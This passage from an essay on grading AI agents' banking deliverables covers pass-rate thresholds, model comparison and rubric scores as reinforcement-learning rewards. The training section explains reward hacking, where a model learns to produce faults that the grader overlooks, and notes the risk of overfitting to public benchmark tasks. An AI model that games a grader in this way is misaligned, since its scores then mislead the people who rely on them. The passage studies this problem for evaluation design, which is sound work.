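Suppose a banker spends half an hour deciding whether to keep each draft, and keeps 69% of them. This saves time overall if each kept draft saves more than about 43 minutes of work (30 / 0.69). The BankerToolBench tasks took bankers five hours on average, so a draft could need a lot of repair and still save enough time.

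The 69% figure is based on what the bankers said they would do, and nobody measured how much time they would have saved. In a separate survey, 129 current and former bankers rated the AI tools they had used at work only 3.12 out of 5 for usefulness. When asked about limitations, 78% cited too many errors and 66% cited the amount of manual review needed. A draft that looks finished can take longer to check than one with obvious gaps, particularly if some of its figures are invented.

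A draft needs different critical criteria from finished work. The wrong accent colour could embarrass a bank in front of a client but hardly matters to an analyst who is going to reformat the slides. Live formulas and clear sources matter more in a draft, because the analyst has to trace and change the figures. A workbook of correct but typed-in numbers might satisfy someone who only wants the answer, yet be nearly useless as a starting point. Lowering the threshold from 80% to, say, 50% would not fix this, because an output could reach 50% by meeting formatting criteria and still fail everything the analyst depends on.

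Examiners make the same distinction between uses. Zieky and Perie describe a university that admits graduate students who are not native English speakers. Its English department may need to require a higher language score than its mathematics department, and a compromise score could suit neither department.

### Scores for comparing models

A researcher comparing models to find the better one does not need a line for acceptable work. Lau and colleagues recommend using the mean score, which varied by only one or two percentage points between runs and ranked the nine models in the same order in all three runs. Seven of the nine models tied at a pass rate of 1%.

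The researchers also used their blind comparisons of paired deliverables to test whether the scores match bankers' preferences. The table shows how often bankers preferred the model with the higher score, excluding ties.

| Models compared | Comparisons | Formatting | Accuracy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and Grok 4 | 48 | 100% | 97.7% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 51.7% | 82.6% | 75.9% |

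GPT-5.4's mean score was about 27 points above Grok 4's, and bankers nearly always agreed with the ranking. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 was only five points. Bankers still favoured GPT-5.4 for accuracy but were almost evenly split on formatting. The designers intended this pattern, since the rubrics give the most weight to technical correctness, but a user who cares mainly about presentation might choose differently.

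Mean scores cannot separate every pair of models either. In November 2026, Hahn, Sonwalkar and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the top four configurations in DeepFinance, which has only 21 tasks, each graded against an average of 84 criteria.

### Scores as training rewards

Mean scores also suit training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded behaviour more likely. This works only if some attempts receive higher rewards than others.

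Lau and colleagues trained Qwen 3 4B and the larger Qwen 3 32B on rubric scores, using 16 attempts at each task from each model. More than half of the attempts scored zero, and over 85% scored below 10%. One of their two training methods, Dr. GRPO, compares attempts at the same task, so a task on which all attempts score the same provides nothing to learn from. Discarding such tasks left 60 of the 80 training tasks for the smaller model and 72 for the larger one. On 20 tasks kept out of training, the larger model's score rose from 3% to 12% with Dr. GRPO and to 14% with the other method, DPO, which contrasts the best and worst attempts. The smaller model made similar gains.

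Rewarding only attempts that met every critical criterion would have provided far less training signal. Even GPT-5.4 met them all on only 2% of tasks. If each attempt had a 2% chance, all 16 attempts would fail on 72% of tasks (0.98¹⁶), and those tasks would provide no training signal. The small models would almost never have received a reward. With the mean score, an attempt that got the inputs right and the valuation wrong could receive a higher reward than one that got both wrong.

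A model that passes more often could learn from a gate, but three things may go wrong:

- **The model may neglect everything outside the gate.** Workbook B would earn the full reward.
- **Training may reward undetected faults.** Suppose 1% of attempts are flawless and the rest each have one critical fault. With Gandalf's error rates, the gate passes about half of the flawless attempts and 10% of the faulty ones, so about 95% of the rewards go to faulty work. The model may then learn to produce whatever the grader overlooks, which researchers call reward hacking.
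- **The gate stops being independent evidence.** Once training has pushed a model to pass certain checks, a higher pass rate on those checks says less about the faults that nobody listed.

Mean scores are open to reward hacking too, because the grader sometimes passes criteria that an output has not met. Lau and colleagues cite research suggesting that a grader needs to be about 85% accurate for training. Gandalf's 88.2% accuracy meets that threshold for single criteria, but not for a gate that combines ten of them.

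One compromise is to train on the mean score and keep the gate for testing. Lau and colleagues ask developers not to train on the benchmark, and they have built unreleased tasks to detect models overfitted to the public ones. Those tasks can reveal memorised answers, but they are less likely to reveal a blind spot shared by the public and unreleased rubrics, since the same process produced both. Finding such a blind spot would take new readiness ratings from professionals who do not see the rubric.

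### What to publish with a pass rate

Zieky and Perie advise examiners to keep records detailed enough for someone to reconstruct and defend every step later. The records should cover why the examiners chose the method, who the judges were, how they were trained, what the judges decided at each stage, and why anyone later moved the line. Cizek, Bunch and Koons's 2004 teaching module, *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods*, quotes professional standards that also call for reporting the measurement error near each cut score and the consistency of the resulting classifications.

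Grading error also matters for agents when a score is close to the passing threshold. Random grading error on a 150-criterion workbook is roughly three percentage points, so a workbook that would average 83% over many gradings would fall below an 80% threshold in about one grading out of six.

For an agent benchmark, a useful report would include:

- **The intended use.** State whether passing means ready to send, ready after light edits or worth keeping as a draft, and which error the line is meant to avoid.
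- **The full rule.** Give the threshold, the critical criteria and the number of attempts, along with the model, harness, grader and date.
- **The mean score and each pass rate side by side.** Include the number of tasks and a margin of error.
- **The counts behind the line.** Show how many outputs above and below it professionals accepted. Four numbers from Lau and colleagues would replace the 44% limit with the actual share.
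- **A test on new outputs.** Measure how well the line predicts ratings that played no part in choosing it.
- **Results for human work.** If the line fails many deliverables that professionals have already sent to clients, it is probably too strict or the grader is.
- **Results at nearby thresholds.** Report the pass rate at 75% and 85% as well as 80%, and how often grading the same output again changes the verdict.
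- **The verdict on every criterion.** A bank, a software company and a researcher can then each draw the line that suits their own use without grading the work again.
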